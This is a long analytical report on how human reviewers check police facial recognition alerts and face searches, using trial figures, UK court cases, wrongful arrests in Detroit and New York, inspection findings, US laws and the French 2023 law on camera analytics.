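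### How the police responded

The Metropolitan Police saw a draft of the London report but chose not to use their right of reply. After publication, Duncan Ball, a senior officer in the force, objected to the report's "negative and unbalanced tone". Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, also quotes him arguing that the deployments had found wanted offenders and that the public would expect the police to try new methods.

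The force preferred to divide errors by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of 0.1%. News reports put the rate at 81%, because only eight of the 42 alerts were confirmed as correct. The 81% counts rejected alerts and people lost in the crowd as errors, although nobody checked them. Neither rate measures the reviewers' performance, which is better judged by the 14 mistaken stops out of 22.

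South Wales Police were happier with their evaluation. Richard Lewis, a senior officer there, said it gave a "balanced perspective", according to the BBC's *Police facial recognition 'needs considerable investment'*.

Both trials used software that is now old, and by 2024–25 nearly all of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were correct, so the trials' low precision is a poor guide to the technology today. Officers can still act before a reviewer has decided, however good the software is.

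### The Bridges case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, took South Wales Police to court. He said their cameras had filmed him twice, once on a shopping street and once at a defence exhibition. The High Court dismissed his claim in 2019, but he won an appeal in August 2020 on three of his five grounds (Deka Chambers, *Judgment in Bridges*, 2020).

The appeal judges held that the rules left the police too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Fussey and colleagues argue that the judges overlooked the discretion officers use when they decide whether a match is right.

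In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal also considered the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to take account of how their decisions may affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. Bridges argued that the police had not found out whether their software was biased. The High Court had been satisfied partly because of what it called a fail-safe: two people, including at least one police officer, had to decide to act on a match before anyone approached the person.

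The Court of Appeal found this insufficient for three reasons. The equality duty concerns how a public body makes decisions, so a safeguard against bad outcomes cannot replace it. People also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers, which is why judges in criminal trials must warn juries about identification evidence. And a check on each match did not address Bridges's complaint that the police had never obtained information about possible bias.

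The police had offered statistics from an officer, Dominic Edgell, who reviewed 290 alerts from after the Champions League final and found 82 true and 208 false. Of the alerts about men, 66% were false, compared with 82% of those about women. He attributed many of the false alerts about women to two people with generic-looking faces, and concluded that he had seen no bias. Nearly everyone in both the true and the false alerts was white.

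The judges replied that these figures covered only people who had triggered alerts. To test for bias, the police would also need to know who had walked past without triggering one, and the system deleted that data immediately to protect people's privacy. There were 124 false alerts for men and 84 for women, but these counts alone don't show which sex was more likely to trigger one. Men were more likely to if equal numbers of men and women passed the cameras, whereas women were more likely to if twice as many men as women passed.

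Human review could not be relied on to remove such a bias, even if reviewers treated everyone alike. Suppose equal numbers of men and women pass a camera, and the software raises 10 false alerts about men and 20 about women. If reviewers reject half of each group's false alerts, 5 men and 10 women are still stopped by mistake. Review halves the number of mistaken stops, but a woman is still twice as likely as a man to be wrongly stopped.

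The judges criticised the force because it had "never sought to satisfy themselves", either directly or through independent testing, that the software was free of unacceptable bias (quoted in Goulding, 2021, a presentation on the case). They did not find that the software was biased, but they hoped that other forces planning to use the technology would do everything reasonable to find out whether it was.

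## Live facial recognition in Britain since 2024

The Metropolitan Police now use live facial recognition most weeks, often at two places on the same day, and the software makes far fewer mistakes than it did in the early trials. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and the software raised 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and made no arrests as a result of the false alerts.

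If reviewers rejected those four false alerts and accepted all the others, review raised precision from 99.5% (2,067 of 2,077 alerts) to 99.7% (2,067 of 2,073). Even perfect review could have added only half a percentage point, but avoiding a stop still mattered to the four people involved. Review may not have spared all four, since officers sometimes lose people in the crowd. Ten false alerts are too few to show how often reviewers catch them, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

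The same figures limit how many wanted people the reviewers could have missed. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a true match records it as a false alert, and only four recorded false alerts did not lead to a conversation. Provided that reviewers logged every rejection, they wrongly rejected at most four true matches. They therefore accepted at least 99.8% of true alerts and about 60% of false ones. Howard's volunteers, who saw difficult pairs labelled "same person", accepted 72% of true matches and 25% of false ones.

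The police reviewers were much better at accepting true matches, but they may have achieved this partly by accepting almost every alert, as the laboratory experiments predicted reviewers would when false alerts are rare. Another possibility is that the few false alerts left at a high threshold involve very close lookalikes.

### A higher threshold

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) set out how the Metropolitan Police's threshold and error rate changed. The force's deployment log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), continues the series to mid-October 2026.

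| Period | Threshold | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 0.60 until June, 0.64 from 25 July | 2.1% of alerts |
| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 0.64 | None of 453 |
| 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 0.64 | 12 |
| 6 January to 16 October 2026 | 0.64 | 17 of about 2,880 (0.6%) |

The share of alerts that were false fell by roughly three quarters between the first period and the following year. Locations and watchlists also changed, so the change in threshold may not explain the whole fall. Still, the fall is larger than the 40% reduction that reviewers could have achieved in 2024–25, and it required no extra work from officers.

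The higher threshold makes the system miss more wanted people, but these figures do not show how many walked past the cameras with scores between 0.60 and 0.64.

### When an alert counts as true

The College of Policing defines a "true alert" as one where someone has determined that the two pictures show the same person. It becomes a "confirmed true alert" once officers have spoken to the person and established who they are. A "false alert" is one that the reviewer rejects from the pictures alone. If officers discover the mistake only after approaching the person, the alert is a "confirmed false alert".

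Under the College's definitions, a false alert is confirmed only if officers approached the person, so a large number of confirmed false alerts would mean that reviewers were accepting bad matches. The 2026 log has separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed alerts, and it lists all 17 false alerts as confirmed. If the force follows the College's definitions, officers approached all 17 people and the reviewers caught none of the software's mistakes, which would be a worse record than in 2024–25. But the log does not define its columns, and the force may instead count any alert that it is sure was false as confirmed, whether or not anyone spoke to the person.

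About 49 of the alerts logged as true are unconfirmed. Some probably involve people who disappeared before officers reached them. At Tottenham Court Road on 23 April, for example, two of the 14 alerts were unconfirmed, and the log lists outcomes for only 12. If all 49 were false, the software's precision in 2026 would be 97.7% instead of 99.4%. That is still high, and the evidence for it is much firmer than for the early South Wales figures, which relied on the reviewers' opinions.

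The College describes "application accuracy" as the combined accuracy of the software and the human decision. Forces measure it with two rates: the share of watchlisted people who trigger a correct alert when they pass the camera, and the share of all passers-by who trigger a false one. Neither rate depends on the reviewer's performance, because the first counts correct alerts regardless of the reviewer's decision and the second combines confirmed false alerts with other false alerts. A reviewer who rejected all ten of London's false alerts would have the same "application accuracy" as one who accepted all ten. Dividing confirmed false alerts by all false alerts would distinguish the two reviewers.

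Under the College of Policing's guidance, the person operating the system assesses the alert and passes it to an officer on the street, who makes the final decision whether to approach. The Metropolitan Police's policy makes the street officer responsible for deciding whether the match is "viable". This avoids one problem from the earlier trials, where officers outside made a stop even though reviewers in the van had rejected the match. But the officer has to compare the faces while keeping the person in sight.

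### Eight of the ten were Black

Eight of the ten people in the 2024–25 false alerts were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025). Big Brother Watch called this "disturbing". The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether this result is significant depends on what share of passers-by were Black. If every passer-by were equally likely to trigger a false alert and 30% were Black, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people only about once in 600 such years. If 40% were Black, it would happen about once in 80 years, and if half were, about once in 18. In the 2021 census, 13.5% of Londoners were Black. Police often place cameras in areas where the share is higher, but chance is a convincing explanation only if close to half of the people who passed them were Black.

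This could be because the software is less accurate for Black faces or because of who is on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory points out that the make-up of the list can affect which groups get more false alerts. If Black people are over-represented on it, a Black passer-by has more chances to resemble someone listed. Ten alerts are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Laboratory tests have found that false alert rates differ between demographic groups at low thresholds. The National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test of the Corsight software found that, at a threshold of 50 with an 18,000-image watchlist, about one in 375 Black women would trigger a false alert, while White volunteers triggered none. The laboratory judged the software inequitable at that setting because the difference was statistically significant and the rate for Black women exceeded the College's suggested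 limit of 1 in 1,000.

At a threshold of 55, the differences were not statistically significant, but the software raised only seven false alerts, involving three people, so the test was unlikely to detect anything but a very large difference. At 63, the software raised no false alerts, and the laboratory judged it equitable.

The Metropolitan Police use different software, made by NEC, which the laboratory tested in 2023. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* reports that at thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58, significantly more Black volunteers than Asian or white ones triggered false alerts. Pete Fussey, who co-wrote the evaluation of the early London trials, told the site that the test results do not support the force's claims that there is no bias. The force has kept its threshold at 0.60 or higher since 2020, and one of its directors told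 the High Court that the test found no significant differences by race or gender. Nobody in the case challenged her description, and the judges did not examine the test report.

### The stop of Shaun Thompson

Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of violence, walked past police cameras near London Bridge on 23 February 2024. The software matched him to his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breach of bail, after he was accused of causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

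The officers had a new picture of Thompson and a watchlist picture of a man who looked very like him. According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that he was the man on the watchlist, but they questioned him anyway and made him prove who he was. They wanted his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him when he refused. Thompson showed them a copy of his passport photograph on his phone, which confirmed his identity. The officers also considered the Police National Computer's information about his brother, and then ended the stop. SW Londoner reports that it lasted 30 minutes.

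The software and the reviewer can both mistake a man for his brother if the two look very alike. The software measures facial proportions, which may be the same in both men. A second reviewer would have the same difficulty as the first, and raising the match threshold might not help, because the brothers' faces could score higher than two poor photographs of one person.

Evidence other than the pictures settled the matter, and police already had some of it, since the record of the alleged assault connected the two men. A note on the brother's watchlist entry that he had a close lookalike could have prompted the officers to ask Thompson's name first and check it against that record. But police would then be keeping information about an innocent man in order to avoid stopping him.

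A person who resembles someone on a watchlist can expect more than one false alert. The National Physical Laboratory's breakdown by race and sex implies that a single Black woman set off five of the seven false alerts at a threshold of 55. Thompson told the court he was scared of being wrongly identified again. Unless police update the watchlist or warn their colleagues, he could trigger an alert whenever he passes a camera being used to look for his brother.

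### Does an alert justify a stop?

An alert needs no special legal justification if it leads only to a voluntary question, because anyone may decline to talk to a police officer who has no power to detain them. This does not apply if the person cannot leave. The judges described Thompson as "stopped, detained and questioned".

Under the current policies of the Metropolitan Police and British Transport Police, an alert alone is not grounds for an arrest, search or detention, but officers should generally approach the person if the match passes review. An officer who doubts a match is therefore likely to resolve the doubt by talking to the person, as happened to Thompson before the Metropolitan Police adopted its current policy.

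Continuing despite a doubt can be statistically reasonable. In the first eight months of 2024, about 47 alerts were true for each false one. Suppose that officers doubt 5% of true matches and 50% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a doubted match is true are 47 × (0.05 ÷ 0.50), or 4.7 to one, which is a probability of 82%. With the software's precision in 2024–25, the probability would be 95%, so an officer's doubts should count for less as the software improves.

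If officers follow that argument, they will override their own judgement in nearly every case, and the human check will protect hardly anyone. The argument also applies only to an officer who knows nothing beyond the two pictures. A passport or a plausible explanation that the photograph shows a brother can change the odds far more than another look at the pictures, but officers who trust the software may be slow to accept either. Once officers have approached someone, the quality of the check depends mostly on what proof they will accept and how long they keep the person waiting before accepting it.

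### What the High Court decided

Thompson brought his case with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who had seen officers stop him. They first challenged the policy then in force. The Metropolitan Police replaced that policy in September 2024, and the two sides settled that part of the claim in December, with a payment to Thompson. Only the challenge to the new policy remained.

The claimants argued that the policy left officers too much freedom to decide where, why and against whom to use the cameras, and so breached the rights to private life, free expression and assembly. The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows the cameras to be used only in hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and important infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person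 will be nearby. It also has detailed rules on who may go on a watchlist. The judges found these limits clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, unlike the South Wales policies that the Court of Appeal rejected in the Bridges case.

The ruling has little bearing on whether human review works. The claimants did not ask the court to decide whether using the cameras was proportionate, or whether the force had met its duty to consider the effects on different racial groups. Both sides agreed on how reviewers handle alerts, so the judges had no reason to examine how well the reviewers do it. The judges also did not rule on whether the officers had treated Thompson lawfully.

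Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, said in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that the judgment confirmed the force was "right" as well as acting lawfully. The judges had deliberately avoided ruling on whether it was right, saying the merits of the technology were for others to decide.

Parliament has not passed a law specifically about live facial recognition, which is one of Big Brother Watch's main complaints. The Home Office consulted on a new legal framework for the technology from December 2025 to February 2026. A statute could set limits that the court had no power to impose, including a standard for how accurately reviewers must compare faces.

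### Arrests, faces and the cost of being wrong

The police base their case on results, citing 962 arrests from deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. More than a quarter of the arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including men suspected of rape and strangulation. There were about 160 arrests for each person officers spoke to because of a false alert. The force also says that 85% of Londoners support its use of the cameras, though the BBC describes the survey question as being about locating serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk.

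Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. There were more than twice as many alerts as arrests, which supports this, but watchlists also include offenders who are subject to court orders.

In July 2025, live facial recognition cameras in Lewisham flagged Oghenekaro Adeda, a registered sex offender whom a court had banned from using software that hides browsing history. He was on the watchlist so that officers could check whether he was obeying the order. They found that he was using such software, and he was jailed for it. It is fair to ask whether such checks justify scanning a shopping street, but a reviewer comparing two faces cannot answer that question.

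Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who objects to scanning everyone, called in February 2026 for a pause in the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition. According to the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), she argued that the force was using the cameras without clear legal authority or transparency, and that they disproportionately affected Black and brown communities. An earlier London Assembly release reported 804 arrests from nearly two million faces scanned since 2020, a rate of 0.04%.

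That percentage mainly reflects how few passers-by are on the watchlist, and better software or more careful reviewers could barely change it. Critics object that for each arrest, the police process the faces of thousands of people who are not suspected of anything. In Bridges, however, the Court of Appeal regarded the effect on someone who passes the camera without triggering an alert as negligible, and did not think it became weightier because many other people were affected too.

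### An empty railway pilot

London's high precision depends on how many wanted people walk past the cameras as well as on the software. In 2024–25, the cameras produced about one true alert for every 1,500 faces and one false alert for every 315,000.

British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces in their railway pilot and got one false alert and no true ones. At London's rates, they would have had about 217 true alerts and one false one. The false alert rate was therefore similar to London's, as far as anyone can tell from a single case, but precision was zero because there were no true alerts.

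It is harder to say why there were none. Perhaps few people on the watchlist used those stations while the cameras were running. The software may also have missed some of them because of the lighting, the camera angle or poor watchlist pictures. A test with staff on the watchlist could show whether it did.

The pilot shows that a precision figure from one deployment can badly mislead reviewers in another. If the reviewer who received the pilot's one alert had heard that 99.5% of alerts in London were correct, it would have seemed almost certain that the person on the screen was wanted. But the pilot had by then scanned many thousands of faces without a match, which was a reason for much more caution. With so few alerts, reviewers also have plenty of time to examine each one, although in the early London trials a long wait seemed to make officers keener to act.

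### Checking a claim of no false alerts

Essex Police, who use Corsight's software, have reported no false alerts, a claim that can be checked for plausibility against the National Physical Laboratory's test. With a threshold of 55 and 18,000 images on the watchlist, the laboratory expects one false alert for every 5,700 people. A force that scanned 100,000 faces at those settings should get about 18 false alerts, and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting none.

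A record of no false alerts is much more plausible at other settings. With 1,800 images on the watchlist, the expected false alert rate falls to 1 in 57,000, so the force would expect fewer than two false alerts from 100,000 faces and would have about a 17% chance of getting none. A higher threshold has a similar effect. A record of no false alerts therefore means little without the number of faces scanned, the length of the watchlist and the threshold.

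The laboratory's false-alert rate is also uncertain, because one woman apparently set off five of the seven false alerts. Without her, the rate would be about 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 5,700. A few people like her in a real crowd could raise it.

False alerts in London were less frequent than the laboratory had predicted. Its 2023 test of the NEC software predicted one false alert per 6,000 people at a threshold of 0.60 with a watchlist of 10,000 images. From January to early September 2024, when the force used that threshold most of the time, it recorded one per 33,435 people. One possible reason is that the test watchlist had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and equal numbers of men and women. Black women triggered the most false alerts in the later Corsight test, which used the same set of images, and a real watchlist may contain far fewer women they could be mistaken for.

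The other possible reason is that the police logged some false alerts as true because nobody established who the person was. Essex could rule this out by publishing the number of true alerts for which officers established the person's identity.

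## Face searches from camera footage and the wrongful arrests that followed

Police also use face recognition after a crime to identify someone in a picture. An officer takes a still from CCTV, a phone or social media, and software compares the face with a database of photographs of known people, usually taken after earlier arrests. Every police force in England and Wales runs these retrospective searches, according to the UK government, while POST counted only 13 of the 43 forces using live facial recognition in March 2026.

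Reviewers of a retrospective search can take as long as they like, because nobody has to catch a person walking past a camera. But a wrongly matched person has a harder time correcting the mistake. Shaun Thompson could show officers near London Bridge a picture of his passport. Someone wrongly matched in a retrospective search may not learn of it until police come to arrest them months later, when they no longer remember the day in question.

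### From a still to a suspect

In Britain, a trained operator searches the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images, and looks through the faces the software returns. If one seems to match, the operator passes it to the investigating officer, who compares the pictures again and should consider all the other evidence. *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* explains the official rule that a result is intelligence, not evidence. The result can suggest whom to investigate but does not prove who was in the footage.

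Each step can go wrong. The officer may choose a bad still, and the operator may pick a lookalike from the list, as people often did in the experiments with Australian passport photographs. The investigator may then look at the same two pictures, agree with the operator, and count that agreement as confirmation. A judge who approves an arrest warrant usually knows only what the investigator includes in the application.

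The culprit may also not be in the database, and the operator can't tell whether he is. Suppose an operator picks the culprit from three quarters of the lists that include him, and picks a lookalike from a quarter of the lists that don't. If 40 of 100 lists include the culprit, the operator passes on 30 right names and 15 wrong ones, a precision of 67%. If only ten do, an equally skilled operator passes on seven or eight right names and 22 or 23 wrong ones, and precision falls to 25%.

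### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The shop's security contractor gave police the camera footage. In March 2019, a Michigan State Police analyst ran a face search on a grainy still from it.

The search returned 243 photographs. Records from a later lawsuit show that an old driving licence picture of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a nearby suburb, was ninth in the software's ranking. The analyst passed over the eight faces above it and wrongly judged Williams the best match.

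The report sent to Detroit carried a printed warning that it was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. A detective then showed the security contractor a line-up of six photographs that included Williams's. The contractor had not been in the shop during the theft and had seen the thief only on the video. She picked Williams, and police obtained a warrant.

Officers arrested him outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Nobody had asked him where he was on the day of the theft. When detectives showed him the still, he held it next to his face and told them it wasn't him. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

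The second person who supported the analyst's match had compared Williams's photograph with the same poor video, so investigators never obtained a second piece of evidence. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. His estimate was rough, but it implies that correct identification depends almost entirely on corroboration.

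### Why a witness is not an independent check

Even a witness who saw the crime can make the same mistake. Particle News' *City watchdog urged to probe NYPD facial recognition after wrongful arrest* summarises the case of Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested for indecent exposure in April 2025 after a search matched him to a police photograph. He spent two days in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in July, after his phone data indicated he had been elsewhere.

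The woman who reported the crime picked Williams from a photo line-up. The New York Times reported that she had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter than Williams. A detective could have compared that description with his recorded height and weight before showing her his photo. The detective could also have sought the phone data before the arrest instead of after it.

Face-search software picks out people who look like the person in the footage. If one of them is innocent and is put in a line-up, the witness is much more likely to choose him than any of the other faces, because he was selected for his resemblance to that person. Police may have chosen the other faces only to fit a general description.

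Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect from a line-up of six 70% of the time. If police suspected an innocent man for a reason unrelated to his appearance, such as his car being nearby, he should look no more like the culprit than the other five do. A witness who picks somebody from 60% of such line-ups will therefore pick him 10% of the time. When a witness picks the suspect, the odds that he is guilty are multiplied by 0.70 ÷ 0.10, or 7, which would raise a 25% probability of guilt to 70%.

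Suppose instead that software found him, and that he looks enough like the culprit that the witness would pick him half the time even if he were innocent. Her choice then multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.4, which raises the same 25% to 32%. These percentages are invented, but a detective who treats the second identification like the first will greatly overestimate the case against the suspect.

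The line-up may also alter the witness's memory. After picking a face, she may remember that face when she testifies, and sound more certain than she was at the line-up.

Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance is much more useful. Phone records, bank transactions, fingerprints and stolen goods are no more likely to implicate an innocent lookalike than any other innocent person. An alibi can clear the lookalike, but it gets harder to establish with time, and police arrested Robert Williams 15 months after the theft.

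*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that police in Jacksonville, Florida, also skipped this stage. They treated the software's candidates as probable cause, the standard American police must meet to arrest someone, instead of as leads to investigate.

### What inspectors found in Britain

British police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, or about 800 a day, and 74% returned at least one possible match. These figures come from an inspection by HMICFRS, the official police inspectorate for England and Wales, as reported in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. POST gives 252,798 searches for 2024.

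The inspectorate's November 2026 report covers police forces and the National Crime Agency, which investigates organised crime. According to passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not always look for enough corroboration before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action.

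"Some investigators" could mean anything from a few careless officers to a widespread problem. But even if only a few didn't know the rule, that finding is serious. While investigators who know the rule may break it under pressure, those who never learned it will see no reason to look for more evidence, and an operator's careful wording may not help.

The inspectors also found people searching with blurred pictures and pictures showing several faces. Forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the database can still turn up as candidates.

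In 2025, the inspectorate itself urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the available databases before closing any investigation, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports. Such searches are a sensible way to find missed suspects, but an investigation that is about to close has usually run out of other evidence, so police will most welcome a match when it is hardest to corroborate.

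The report says the software is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which police already knew. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Liberty Investigates, the journalism unit of a civil liberties group, describes how police chiefs raised the threshold for a match in 2024 to reduce the bias, then reversed the change after forces complained about losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Returning to the lower threshold left operators and investigators with many more false matches to reject. The Home Office expected to bring a new algorithm into use in 2026.

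The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, also found weak controls. Police complied with its requirements less well for retrospective searches than for live facial recognition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Live cameras attract protesters, journalists and lawsuits, but police run retrospective searches at a desk, and the person whose face comes up may never find out.

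The Home Office promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published a week before the inspectors' report. The inspectors said the lack of a comprehensive law governing the technology made it harder for forces to know what safeguards they needed.

### Two search units in New York

The New York police policy *Facial Recognition* (2026) says the department compares images with a gallery of arrest and parole photographs and combines the results with human analysis and further investigation. Under the policy, a match is a lead and not probable cause.

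A city audit examined how the force's Intelligence Division applied such rules. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that the division ran about 26,000 analyses in 2025, about a third of them without a supervisor's review. The city's Department of Investigation made 17 recommendations.

That leaves nearly 9,000 analyses without a required check. To know whether the checks on the other 17,000 or so were useful, the auditors would need to count how often supervisors rejected an analyst's match and how often they were right to.

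Investigators also broke policy by searching with public photographs of well-known people, presumably when a suspect resembled one and they had no usable picture of the suspect. Researchers at Georgetown University had described the practice in 2019, after New York detectives searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson because a suspected beer thief looked like him. Such a search finds people who look like the actor, so even a reviewer who compares the two faces perfectly learns almost nothing about the thief.

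The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer, had complained about the Intelligence Division in August 2025. Its letter to the city, *NYPD POST Act Violations* (2025), alleged that when the main face identification unit found no match in the approved photographs, a unit within the division ran its own search and found one. In a public statement, the society accused the police of using matches from outside the approved photographs and of getting other city agencies to do searches that the police could not do themselves.

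If that is right, a "no match" from the first unit did not end the search. Searching another database gives police another chance to find the culprit, but it also adds more lookalikes. If the culprit is in neither of two databases and an analyst wrongly picks someone in a quarter of searches, running a second search after every "no match" raises the chance of naming an innocent person from 25% to 44%. The early London trials had a similar weakness, because an officer with a handheld device could act on a match that reviewers in the van had rejected.

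The police say they never arrest anyone solely because of a face match. The arrest of Trevis Williams is consistent with that, since a witness had also picked him out.

### What American rules require

Washington State passed a law in 2020 that requires "meaningful human review" when a public agency uses face recognition to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Colorado followed in 2022. Both states define meaningful human review as review or oversight by one or more people who have the required training and the authority to change the decision.

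The definition specifies who the reviewer is but little about how they must carry out the review. It does not require new evidence, a judgement made without knowing the software's answer, or any test of how many false matches the reviewer accepts. A trained detective who glanced at two photographs and agreed with an analyst would probably satisfy it.

Both states also forbid police to use a match as the sole basis for probable cause. Maryland's 2024 law goes a little further and requires police to obtain additional evidence independently. These rules differ most in how they treat an arrest like Robert Williams's, where police had a match and a line-up based on it.

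| Rule | Is a match plus the resulting line-up enough for an arrest? |
|---|---|
| New York police policy | Apparently, as in the Trevis Williams case |
| Washington and Colorado law | Probably, since the match is not the sole basis |
| Maryland law | Depends on whether a court considers the line-up independent |
| Detroit settlement | No |

Detroit agreed to limit how its police use face matches in June 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit and paid him $300,000. Police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face match, or solely on a match and a line-up that came directly from it. They may not put a candidate in a line-up unless independent and reliable evidence connects that person with the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the risks of facial recognition and to review the cases since 2017 in which police had used it to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can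 enforce the agreement for four years.

The restriction on line-ups is the most important part because it makes detectives look for other evidence before the witness's memory has been influenced, so that a later identification has some value.

### Whether rules change what officers do

Rules that only label a face match an investigative lead have a poor record. Detroit adopted one in 2019. In February 2023, its police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A face search using camera footage had produced her name, and the victim had picked an old photograph of her from a line-up. The woman in the footage was not visibly pregnant, a difference officers could have noticed when they arrived at Woodruff's home. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

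The problem extends beyond Detroit. The Washington Post examined 23 American police departments and reported in January 2025 that 15 of them had arrested people after a face recognition match without any independent evidence. The Post chose departments with detailed records, so its figures don't give a national rate. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, concludes from the newspaper's findings that officers routinely ignore their own protocols and arrest the software's most likely match. His organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wants governments to stop using the technology.

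At a New York City Council hearing in February 2025, Michael Gerber, a deputy police commissioner, acknowledged that staff had not always followed the department's surveillance policies perfectly (citymeetings.nyc, *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches*, 2025).

Detroit's settlement could work better than these internal policies because a court can enforce it and because it names the shortcut that led to the wrongful arrests. Detroit had so few known wrongful arrests that a fall in their number would be weak evidence of success. A better test would be to sample arrest warrants from before and after June 2024 and count how many in each period cite evidence that came neither from the face search nor from a line-up based on it.

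### Few known errors among many searches

Police point out that known wrongful arrests are rare. According to CaraComp, the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, counts at least seven confirmed misidentifications in the United States, six of them involving Black people. British police run hundreds of thousands of searches a year. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for Britain's police chiefs, said in response to the 2026 inspection that forces were committed to using the searches responsibly to bring offenders to justice.

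The association of Britain's elected police and crime commissioners was more uneasy. In December 2025, it said there was no evidence that the database's bias had harmed anyone in an individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design" (APCC, 2025). Less than three months later, Liberty (2026) called for an immediate halt to the rollout of face recognition in response to the wrongful arrest of Alvi Choudhury, whom the technology had misidentified.

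The number of searches is the wrong denominator for a rate of wrongful arrests, because most searches never lead to an arrest. In the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, 4,006 searches by Scottish police produced 81 positive matches (2%), including 24 from a database of child abuse images. In the British inspection, 74% of searches returned a possible match, meaning only that the software found a face similar enough to list.

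If 2% of the 291,341 British searches produced a name that the operator believed, and police arrested half of those people, there would be about 2,900 arrests. Ten wrongful arrests would then amount to one in 29,000 searches, but one in 290 arrests. Only the second rate is a useful measure of the risk to a person whose name comes up.

The number of wrongful arrests is also uncertain. In most known cases, the suspect had a good alibi, a lawyer and some way of learning that police had used face recognition. The count will not include innocent people who plead guilty to avoid a long trial, or people released without being told why police came for them. According to Bot Mutiny, Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch told the Guardian that British police were failing to log searches, so people could become suspects without finding out why. Computer Weekly reports that Scottish police hold almost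 no data on their use of the technology.

To calculate an error rate, police forces would have to record which searches produced a name, whether they arrested that person, what other evidence they had at the time, and how the case ended. Even then, neither a dropped charge nor a conviction would reliably show whether the match was correct.

A police force could measure operators' mistakes more directly by planting tests, as it could with live alerts. It could add searches that use footage of volunteers who are not in the database, so that every name an operator passed on would be wrong. The force would have to tell investigators which names came from the tests before anyone went to make an arrest.

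## Cameras that flag behaviour in Paris and on the London Underground

Some camera software detects events, such as a person on a railway track or an unattended bag, without trying to identify anyone. The alert gives the camera, the time and the type of event, and a reviewer looks at the pictures and decides whether to send somebody. This should be easier than comparing two strangers' faces, because the reviewer can often see the event itself. In trials in Paris and London, however, many of the alerts were correct but required no action from staff.

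### What the French law allowed

Before the 2024 Paris Olympics, France passed a law on 19 May 2023 that authorised a trial until 31 March 2025. Police, fire services and transport security staff could use the software only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, including on the transport serving them. A decree limited the alerts to eight types of event:

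- an abandoned object
- a weapon
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a closed or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement
- too many people in one place
- a fire

The law bans facial recognition and any other use of biometric data in the trial, so the European rule that two people must confirm a match does not apply. An alert cannot by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. Staff must keep control of the software at all times and record what they did about each alert. The Conseil constitutionnel's ruling, *Loi relative aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023), upheld the scheme with reservations, one of which was that local prefects must withdraw permission as soon as the conditions for it no longer hold.

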